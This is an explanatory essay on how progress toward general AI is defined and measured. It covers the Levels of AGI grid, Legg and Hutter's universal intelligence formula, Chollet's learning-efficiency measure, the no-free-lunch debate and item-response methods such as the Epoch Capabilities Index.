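# Measuring progress from narrow competence to general AI capability

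## What separates a narrow system from a general one?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. Narrow AI does one job or a small family of jobs, such as playing chess, filtering spam or predicting the shape of a protein. For most of the field's history, its practical successes were narrow. That changed with large language models, programs that learn to predict text and can then answer questions, write code and operate other software. People disagree about how far the best of these have moved from narrow towards general, and part of the disagreement is about measurement. A chess program is easy to rate because chess has rules and opponents. Rating a system's breadth requires choosing which human activities to include, and nobody has a full list of them.

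The goal of building general AI is older than the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told George Musser for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that many people who say "AGI" now mean superhuman intelligence, or even consciousness.

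### Three systems

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was about as narrow as a system can be, and could not even play draughts. People once used chess to measure machine intelligence because it measures human intelligence fairly well. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) explains why this inference fails for machines. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, using abilities that would also help with many other tasks. A chess program need not have acquired its skill that way, and its play may instead reflect the intelligence of the researchers who built it.

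DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, was an early attempt at breadth. It was a single neural network that used the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for all 604 tasks it was trained on. It played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a real robot arm, using context to determine whether to output words, button presses or joint torques. It did many of these things only moderately well. On more than 450 of the 604 tasks, Gato reached at least half of the expert score, on a scale where zero is random play. The experts were mostly specialist AI programs whose recorded behaviour Gato was trained to imitate. Its conversation was weaker still. In one sample dialogue, it correctly named the capital of France but, when asked for a poem, replied that it did not know what to write.

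A current language model used as an agent is another kind of system. Software runs the model in a loop, in which the model chooses an action, such as a command or a mouse click, receives the result and chooses the next action. One example is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) lists its scores as 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which consists of tasks on a computer desktop; and 41.4% on AutomationBench, another test of agents.

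Gato and Astra both do many things, so counting tasks will not tell them apart. They differ in whether the set of tasks is limited. Gato was a multi-domain system that covered several kinds of task, but its developers had chosen them in advance, and little could be expected of it beyond them. With a language model, as Agüera y Arcas told Musser, the set of things a user can ask for becomes open-ended. That is a better mark of a general system than the number of tasks, though it does not guarantee good answers.

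### Breadth, level, reliability and learning

Discussions of generality often conflate four properties that can vary separately. Two of these are breadth, the range of tasks a system can do at all, and level, how well it does them. Musser contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Deep Blue was also superhuman but narrow, while Gato could do a broad range of tasks at a middling level.

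Reliability is easier to overlook because an average score doesn't show it. A system that scores 70% on a test may solve 70% of the tasks every time and the rest never, or it may solve each task 70% of the time. In the first case, users can learn to work around the failures, but in the second, the system can fail on any task. Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system can produce very different results when it repeats a task, especially when the task has many steps. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors and no chance to correct them, completes a twenty-step task only about 36% of the time.

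The fourth property is the ability to learn new tasks. Deep Blue had essentially no such ability. Gato could learn new tasks, but mainly through further training on demonstrations. Language models can learn a task from instructions and examples in the prompt, without changing their weights. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Legg said that the models of that time learned quickly from the prompt and slowly, over trillions of words, in training. He said they lacked something in between, like the human memory that lets a person hear a name once and recall it the next day.

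A test score is a poor measure of a system's ability to learn. Chollet argues that developers can give a system almost any level of skill by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. Two systems with the same score may therefore perform very differently on a task that neither has seen.

### The Levels of AGI grid

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is the best-known attempt to put breadth and level of performance on one chart. The rows are levels of performance, most of them set by percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for instance, would be compared with that of fluent, literate adults. Of the two columns, "Narrow" covers a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and "General" covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive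 ones such as learning new skills or knowing when to ask for help.

| Level | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | crowd work such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 (2023 versions) |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none in 2023 |
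| 3: Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none in 2023 |
| 4: Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none in 2023 |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | Stockfish, AlphaZero, AlphaFold | none in 2023 |

Chess programs are clearly narrow. Morris and colleagues classify Deep Blue as a narrow system at Level 4 and Stockfish, a later program that no human can match, as a narrow system at Level 5.

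Gato fits neither the narrow column nor the general one well. The narrow column covers a "clearly scoped" task or set of tasks, but Gato's 604 tasks range from captioning images to controlling robot arms. The general column calls for non-physical tasks and for learning, whereas much of Gato's breadth lay in games and in controlling real or simulated bodies. Its row is also uncertain, because the grid compares systems with adults and Gato's published scores mostly compare it with specialist programs. Level 1 is a reasonable guess. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, reports that critics object to the grid because it treats generality as all or nothing. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades generality in five steps instead. The fourth step is successful operation across the majority of human cognitive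 domains, and Gato would fall somewhere below that.

Astra plainly belongs in the general column, but its row is harder to determine. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated chatbots as "Emerging AGI" because they were competent at short essays and simple code but weaker at most other things, including mathematics. The point about mathematics no longer holds. To reach "Competent AGI", though, a system must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Percentage scores do not establish this, because a score of 72.6% on desktop tasks, for example, does not show how many skilled office workers would have done better.

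It is also unclear how many tasks are enough. Morris and colleagues deliberately propose no benchmark and leave the list of tasks open, and their wording suggests more than one pass mark. They ask for a given performance on "most" tasks, and for practical purposes they would accept a system that passes the majority of a future benchmark. Elsewhere they expect the required share to be very high, though probably short of 100%. They also write that identifying tasks that people can typically do and a system cannot is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at a given level. Astra has a serious case for Level 2 under the majority rule but probably fails under the last one, since today's systems still fail at some basic tasks. The launch essay of the DeepMind Institute, a forum for essays on AGI that Legg co-directs, acknowledges these failures, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google DeepMind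 launches the DeepMind Institute*. Without a settled pass mark, the grid is much less useful as a test than as a vocabulary.

### Three short definitions of AGI

Under OpenAI's charter, AGI means systems that are highly autonomous and "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Taken literally, measuring this would mean listing paid jobs, weighting them by value and counting those in which the system does better than people. Morris and colleagues like that the definition includes a measure, but object that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear price. They add that law or custom might keep a system from doing a job it is able to do, so a measure based on actual earnings would understate its ability. The charter also requires autonomy, which they treat as a separate choice about how people use a system. OpenAI now relies less on the charter's wording.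 In Altman (2026), *Our principles*, the company's mission is still to make AGI benefit everyone, but the text does not define AGI.

Legg defines AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. He told Patel that he would test for it in two stages. The machine would first take a broad suite of tests with human scores for comparison. If it passed, people would then search deliberately for ordinary cognitive tasks at which it still fell short, and if they could not find any with some effort, it would be an AGI for all practical purposes. Legg later called this "minimal AGI", and reserved "full AGI" for the whole range of human cognition, up to new scientific theories and symphonies. By then he wanted the search to last months, with full access to the system's details, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"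 by 2028*. The test's weakness is that a pass depends on how hard people search, which makes it much harder to establish than a failure.

Chollet defines intelligence (rather than AGI) as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. On this view, no single skill demonstrates intelligence unless that skill is learning across a broad range of tasks. A test of intelligence should therefore measure how much experience a system needs before it can handle something new.

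These definitions can give different verdicts on the same machine. Suppose developers trained a system on demonstrations of every existing job, and it did all of them better than people but could not learn a new one. It would meet OpenAI's definition. Chollet would credit its skill to the developers, and it would fail Legg's test as soon as the searchers invented a new job. OpenAI's definition also requires much higher performance than Legg's. Morris and colleagues match Legg's to "Competent AGI" and OpenAI's to "Exceptional AGI", two levels higher. When company leaders announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, they did not specify which definition they meant.

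### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems on equal terms. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. The choice of group can change the result. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, whereas Levels of AGI calls for adults with the relevant skill. A mediocre translation program would beat nearly everyone in the first group and lose to most of the second. Levels of AGI breaks its own rule when it rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because its pictures are better than most people can draw, rather than comparing it with people who can draw.

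A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath have reached 97.6%, which leaves little room to show that a later model is better. Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test items or close copies of them, so a high score may reflect memorization. The usual remedy is to keep the test questions private, and Burnell and colleagues also propose that an independent third party audit the tasks and results.

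A harness is the software that supplies a model's inputs, tools and memory during a test. Changing the harness can affect a score more than moving from one model to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model on a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9%, at a lower cost, with a second harness that preserved its internal reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. OpenAI had already found the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

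Neither of Astra's scores is wrong. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal setup, which suits comparisons between models. The other score comes from a setup closer to what a customer might use. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, tools included, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together. They concede that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

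## Can general intelligence be defined precisely enough to measure?

Most definitions of AGI are verbal and leave the reader to decide which tasks count and how much. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to be more precise with an equation that gives any agent a single number. In 2019 Chollet proposed a different equation, based on learning. Both equations are exact, but nobody can compute either, and each depends on a choice that the mathematics does not determine.

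### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what experts' definitions of human intelligence have in common and arrived at an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that acts, such as a program, an animal or a person. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, and it includes the goal.

The agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent then acts. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will show when two coins land, then sees the coins and collects a dollar if it was right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess. Legg and Hutter use rewards instead of instructions because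 they cannot assume that every agent understands language, much as an animal trainer relies on food.

The agent's universal intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The agent is π (pi), and its score is Υ (upsilon). μ (mu) is an environment in E, the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ.

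K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. An irregular string of the same length usually has no description much shorter than itself. A program needs a computer to run on, so the definition also requires a reference machine, an idealized computer that can run any program.

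The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. Some such weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter chose this one to express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Ordinary intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that also fits the four numbers and continues with 58.

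Legg and Hutter use the formula to rank a few agents. An agent that acts at random ranks near the bottom. A simple learner that keeps a table of which action brought reward after each observation ranks higher, and versions that remember more steps or plan further ahead rank higher still. Deep Blue ranks below the simple learner because it can only play chess, which is a single environment with a small weight. AIXI, a theoretical agent, ranks highest. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, favours the simpler ones and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter do not know where a person would rank. Much of the human brain is specialized for human senses, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might score higher.

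### A toy case

The three environments below show how the formula works, though their rewards are invented and real environments have far longer descriptions. The specialist plays perfect chess but is almost useless at anything else. The generalist is fair at the other two games and poor at chess.

| Environment | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 |
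|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin guessing | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Maze | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Chess | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

On machine 1, the shortest descriptions of the coin game, the maze and chess take 1, 2 and 3 bits. The generalist scores (1/2 × 0.6) + (1/4 × 0.5) + (1/8 × 0.2) = 0.45, and the specialist scores 0.20. Machine 2 has the rules of chess built in, so chess takes only 1 bit and the coin game takes 3. Now the specialist scores 0.54 and the generalist 0.30. The ranking reversed only because the computer used to measure complexity changed, since the agents and games are the same.

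### Two objections to the formula

The first objection is that no program can compute K for every environment. Proving that a description is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter program, including those that may run forever, and no general method can tell which programs will eventually finish.

Legg and Hutter accept this, but reply that a definition is different from a test. They compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind, although in practice they can only check for a limited number of regularities. This is a fair answer, but the measure still has to be approximated. Legg and Veness (2011) attempted this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and they concede that building a practical test from the measure "is not straightforward".

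A more serious problem is that *Universal Intelligence* gives so much weight to simple environments that complex ones hardly affect the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text, and describing anything like an office or a laboratory presumably takes far more.

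The weights also depend on the reference machine, as in the toy case. Legg and Hutter knew this and expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, so long as the machines were simple. Switching machines changes the complexity K by no more than a fixed amount, the length of the program that lets one machine simulate the other. That amount is negligible when measuring the complexity of a long string. But K is an exponent in the intelligence formula, so a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

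Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how badly the choice of reference machine can distort an agent's score. For any policy that a computer can follow, such as doing nothing, they construct a reference machine that gives most of the weight to one environment. That environment behaves normally as long as the agent sticks to the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. On such a machine, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI has the highest possible score on its own machine, but it can score close to zero on another that heavily weights an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to permanent zero reward and any other first action leads to permanent full reward. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

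These machines are contrived, and the proofs don't show that ordinary choices of machine give absurd rankings. But excluding contrived machines requires a criterion for which machines are natural, and nobody has found one. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller to rate machines by the length of the programs they need to imitate each other. It failed because the calculation has no stable solution. Another option is to require that the machine be easy to imitate on some standard machine, but then the choice of standard machine needs justifying.

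A universal intelligence score therefore means little until someone chooses the reference machine, which amounts to choosing the weights, just as the designer of any benchmark does. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further by rejecting Occam's razor as a reason for the weights, though it supports the attempt to judge intelligence by decisions across many environments. The theory survives mainly as an ideal, a use that does not require anyone to calculate a score. For example, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, places AGI and superintelligence on a continuum that ends in "Universal AI".

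### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo had already built a usable test on related ideas in the late 1990s. His C-test asks for the next letter in sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m) and grades each question by its complexity. Instead of Kolmogorov complexity (K), it uses a measure that counts a program's running time as well as its length, which makes it computable. Legg and Hutter's main criticism was that the C-test is passive, because the subject predicts what comes next but cannot affect it.

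Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, combined the computable measure with interactive environments. Their test is adaptive, matching the environments to the subject's level. It is also an "anytime" test, so the examiner can stop at any point and still have an approximate score, though a longer test gives a more accurate one. They wanted it to work for people, apes and machines, whether slow or fast.

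A short test cannot sample environments without restriction, because many would provide no information about the agent being tested. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore require each environment to distinguish better agents from worse ones and to respond immediately, so that a few interactions are informative. Rewards must also be balanced so that scores from different environments can be combined properly. They also give complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter's formula does.

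These changes deal with computability and with the excessive weight on simple environments, but they do not settle the choice of machine. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe write that their test measures general intelligence if "unbiased universal machines" generate the environments. Five years later, Leike and Hutter found no accepted way to say which machines are unbiased. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) continues work on such tests by proposing a C-test that takes a language model as its reference. The AGI Society includes the anytime test in its survey of proposals and concludes that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted yet.

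### Chollet's formula

Chollet rejects the idea of a single absolute scale. In his view, any measure of intelligence needs a scope, meaning a set of tasks and a judgement of how valuable each one is, and the only scope that people can sensibly assess is the range of human activities. He then asks how efficiently a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills within that scope. In simplified form:

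intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Skill is how well a system performs in new situations after training. Chollet attributes skill to what the learning process produces rather than to the learner. In his terms, a procedure that trains neural networks to play games is the intelligent system, and a finished network that plays one game is a "skill program".

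He defines the other quantities using the same mathematics of shortest programs as Legg and Hutter. Suppose the shortest program that can do a task well is 1,000 bits long.

- Priors are the share of that program that the system already contains before training. If 100 of the bits are already there, priors are 0.1.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives in training, as a share of the same 1,000 bits. Material that a system has already absorbed does not count again. A slow learner does pay again for information it failed to absorb the first time, so its total can exceed 1.
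- Generalization difficulty is the share of the program that is still missing when one has both the untrained system and the simplest program that would have handled the training situations perfectly. It is high when the test differs a great deal from the training, and zero when the simplest solution to the training situations is good enough for the test.

The formula gives little credit for skill that comes from unlimited data. Chollet illustrates this with a lookup program that stores every situation it has encountered, along with the right response. In a new situation, it uses the response stored for the most similar one. If a developer can generate endless training data, as with a video game, this is enough to master the game, but the program gets no better at anything outside the situations it has stored.

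A system trained on examples that cover nearly every case scores low because hardly any test situation is new to it, which pushes generalization difficulty towards zero, and because its experience, which lowers the score, keeps growing. In an invented example with the task's value set at 1, two systems start with priors of 0.1 and reach a skill of 0.9 on the same task. The first learns from a few examples, with experience of 0.9 and a generalization difficulty of 0.6, and scores 0.9 × 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.54. The second needs examples of nearly every case, so its experience is 2.9 and its generalization difficulty is 0.06, and it scores 0.9 × 0.06 ÷ (0.1 + 2.9) = 0.018. The first system's score is 30 times the second's, although both are equally skilled at the task.

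Hard-coded knowledge doesn't earn a high score either. Deep Blue started with almost everything it needed for chess, so its priors were high and it had very little left to generalize. For a language model, it hardly matters here whether its training text counts as priors or as experience, since both are in the denominator.

Chollet's formula has some of the same weaknesses as Legg and Hutter's. It relies on shortest programs, so it is not computable either, and the value of each task is openly a matter of judgement. Chollet meant it to guide the design of tests, not to be the only correct definition, and he built the ARC puzzles on its principles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, supports the definition but doubts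 that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence. That doubt seems right, because a doctor with thirty years of practice has abilities worth measuring even if she acquired them slowly.

### No free lunch

Some critics think general intelligence cannot be defined precisely enough to measure. They cite David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorem, under which any two optimization methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems. They conclude that no system can be better than another in general, only better suited to particular problems.

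A small case shows why the theorem is true. Suppose a program sees the digits 0, 1, 0, 1 and must guess whether the next is 0 or 1. Two five-digit sequences of 0s and 1s begin this way, one ending in 0 and one ending in 1. If both are equally likely, a program that continues the pattern does no better than one that always guesses the opposite. The same holds for longer sequences, as long as every possible sequence is equally likely.

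The no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that all learners perform equally well on average, assumes that every possible environment carries equal weight. Most possible sequences are patternless, but the environments that people and machines actually encounter are full of regularities: objects persist, seasons return and words follow grammar. A learner that exploits these regularities can outperform others across a huge range of real tasks, though it will do worse in environments that nobody encounters. Legg and Hutter answer the theorem's challenge to their measure of intelligence in this way, since their formula gives more weight to simpler environments.

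Chollet agrees that the tasks in our universe are not a uniform sample of all possible tasks, but he doesn't think this makes human intelligence universal. People are very good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest algorithms. They solve packing puzzles well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains that human bodies did not evolve to climb, but would not survive long on Venus. The theorem therefore allows for broad ability, and how broad human ability is has to be determined by observation.

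### Does general intelligence exist?

In December 2025, two of the best-known people in AI argued publicly about whether general intelligence exists, as The Decoder reports in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, which is highly specialized and only seems general to us. For example, he said people play chess badly compared with machines because they lack the memory to search through many lines of play.

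Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialize to some degree. But he argued that a general architecture can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and large AI models come close to this. He also found it remarkable that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

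LeCun and Hassabis were partly talking about different things. LeCun's evidence concerns how well people perform with the memory they have, while Hassabis was describing what a brain could learn without memory limits. LeCun is right that human abilities are uneven, but that makes human generality limited rather than nonexistent, since a person can learn chess, accountancy and Portuguese, which Deep Blue could not.

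Hassabis's argument about learning anything computable is weaker than it seems. Given enough time, a program that tries every possible solution in turn will also solve any computable problem whose answer it can check, and nobody would call it intelligent. Legg and Hutter made much the same point in 2007, writing that success in the very long run may not take much intelligence. People stand out because they learn so many things within a lifetime, and measuring that ability requires a limit on time or data.

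Both men agreed that the language models of the time were not close to human level. A few weeks after their quarrel, according to Fortune (2026), both told audiences in Davos that these models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis called existing systems "nowhere near" AGI. They made these remarks eight months before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

LeCun has since co-written *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which proposes that researchers stop aiming for generality and instead build systems that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also fill gaps in human ability. This target avoids treating people as the standard of generality. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) also rejects that standard, on the grounds that people fail at tasks that are trivial for machines, such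 as large-scale arithmetic. However, someone still has to decide which tasks are important.

### An artificial scientist

Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, compares definitions of intelligence and settles on adaptation with limited resources. On this view, an AGI would be an artificial scientist. The comparison makes sense because scientists work with limited time and equipment on questions nobody has answered, so they cannot rely on having practised the answers.

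Bennett sorts the ways of making a system more intelligent by what each one maximizes. "Scale-maxing" means adding resources, as the developers of large language models have done. "Simp-maxing" means preferring the simplest form, in the spirit of Occam's razor and AIXI. Bennett proposes a third way, "w-maxing", which means keeping the constraints on what a system does as weak as possible.

Legg and Hutter considered including resource limits in their definition of intelligence but left them out. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just for having a smaller brain. Their formula accounts for how quickly an agent learns from what it observes, but not for how much computation it does between actions.

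The disagreement affects how one judges recent discoveries by AI. Genewein and colleagues mention several, including faster algorithms for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), and say such work is possible today only with a great deal of money and computing. For Legg and Hutter, the resources a system uses don't affect how intelligent it is. If intelligence is adaptation with limited resources, heavy use of them counts against the system, and a test for an artificial scientist would have to record how much computing each discovery took.

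## Can scores from many tests be combined into one measure of capability?

Nobody can compute Legg and Hutter's formula or Chollet's, so people who want one number for a model's capability start from existing tests. Dozens of benchmarks cover mathematics, programming, science questions, video games and office software. Models that are good at one test tend to be good at others. Every single-number measure depends on that pattern, because an average of unrelated scores would mean little.

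### The common factor

In 1904 Charles Spearman found the same pattern in people. Schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and he proposed that a general factor influenced all their marks. Factor analysis, which grew out of his work, is a way to search a table of scores for a few hidden quantities that would account for most of the differences between test-takers.

Several groups applied such methods to earlier language models. In 2023, Burnell and others analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) rather than one. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor, plus a smaller one for knowledge, reading and writing. That same year, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto looked for "observational scaling laws", which relate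 the scores of existing models to the computation used to train them. A single component accounted for about 80% of the variance in benchmark scores across models, and three components for about 97%. The models in these studies are far behind current ones, and the best systems now score near the maximum on many of the tests.

More recent data show the same tendency. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means two tests put the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The correlation was about as high between tests from different fields, such as mathematics and coding, as between tests from the same field.

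Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after the release of Gemini 3 in November 2025, applies principal component analysis to a larger set of scores. This method finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variance, then the next best sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component captured about half the variance, well below Ruan's 80%, perhaps because the newer tests are more varied. Its main weights were all positive and fairly even, so a model scores high on it by doing well at nearly everything. The figure of one half may be slightly too high, because most models had not taken most of the tests and Epoch filled each gap with an estimate based on similar cases.

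### Where the correlation comes from

Two tests can correlate without drawing on the same ability. Among children aged four to sixteen, shoe size correlates with reading skill because both increase with age, but among ten-year-olds the correlation mostly disappears. Language models' scores on different tests can likewise rise together because newer models usually train with more computation and better data, and their developers work on many skills at once.

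Epoch AI warns that shared growth over time affects its own correlations between benchmarks. One of its benchmarks, from the evaluation group METR, covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, even if skill at mathematics and skill at coding are unrelated. Another benchmark, Fiction.liveBench, covers only models released since December 2024, a period short enough for tests to rank some of them differently. A stricter check would compare models with similar release dates and similar amounts of training computation. If the best of these at mathematics is also the best at coding, shared growth alone can't be the reason.

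Epoch AI describes two possible worlds, "deep" and "contingent", in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on each one because customers want models that can do everything. The history of AI has examples of both. Early language models, trained only to predict web text, overtook specialized programs on many language tasks, while AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but useless for anything else.

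The difference matters most for tasks that no developer has trained for. A high overall score is good evidence that a model will do well on such tasks in the deep world, but weak evidence in the contingent world. Epoch suggests looking for an uncontaminated benchmark of some unusual skill and checking whether it correlates with the general component. But outsiders do not know what data the models were trained on, so they cannot easily tell which skills are unusual.

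### From scores to a scale

Even if the common factor is real enough to be useful, plain averaging won't measure it, because models take different tests and the tests differ in difficulty. A model that has taken only easy tests would have a higher average than a better one that has taken only hard tests. Individual benchmarks also saturate quickly, and Epoch AI points out that they are just as uninformative at the low end, where a bad model and a very bad one may both score 0%.

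Examiners have the same problem when pupils sit different exams. They solve it with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and question difficulty on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted the method to AI by treating each benchmark as a single question. Epoch AI's continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*.

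The index gives each model one number, its capability, and each benchmark two, a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. For a model with a capability of 150 and a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 140, the exponent is −0.1 × (150 − 140) = −1, so the expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. If the difficulty is 160 instead, the exponent is +1 and the expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + 2.72), or about 27%.

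A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs to gain about 35 points in capability to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI, Chollet's puzzle benchmark, has a slope of 0.21, so the same rise takes about 13 points. A steeper benchmark better distinguishes models close to its difficulty, but it saturates sooner.

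Benchmarks link models that have never taken the same test. In this invented example, both tests have a slope of 0.1.

- An old model takes only the easy test and scores 50%, so its capability equals that test's difficulty.
- A middle model scores 88% on the easy test, which puts it 20 points above the old model. It also takes the hard test and scores 27%, so the hard test's difficulty is 10 points above the middle model.
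- A new model takes only the hard test and scores 73%. That places it 10 points above the hard test, and so 40 points above the old model.

The formula also predicts that the old model would score about 5% on the hard test. These estimates all depend on the middle model. If its developers had trained it heavily for the hard test, that test would look easier than it is, and the new model's capability estimate would be too low. Real data include many models that link tests in this way, and the fitting procedure finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. Today a model must have at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near the ends of the curve provide little information about its capability.

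Test scores alone do not determine the units of the capability scale. The predicted scores stay the same if 50 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of them are doubled and the slopes are halved. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.6. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A capability of zero therefore has no special meaning, and the scale has no maximum.

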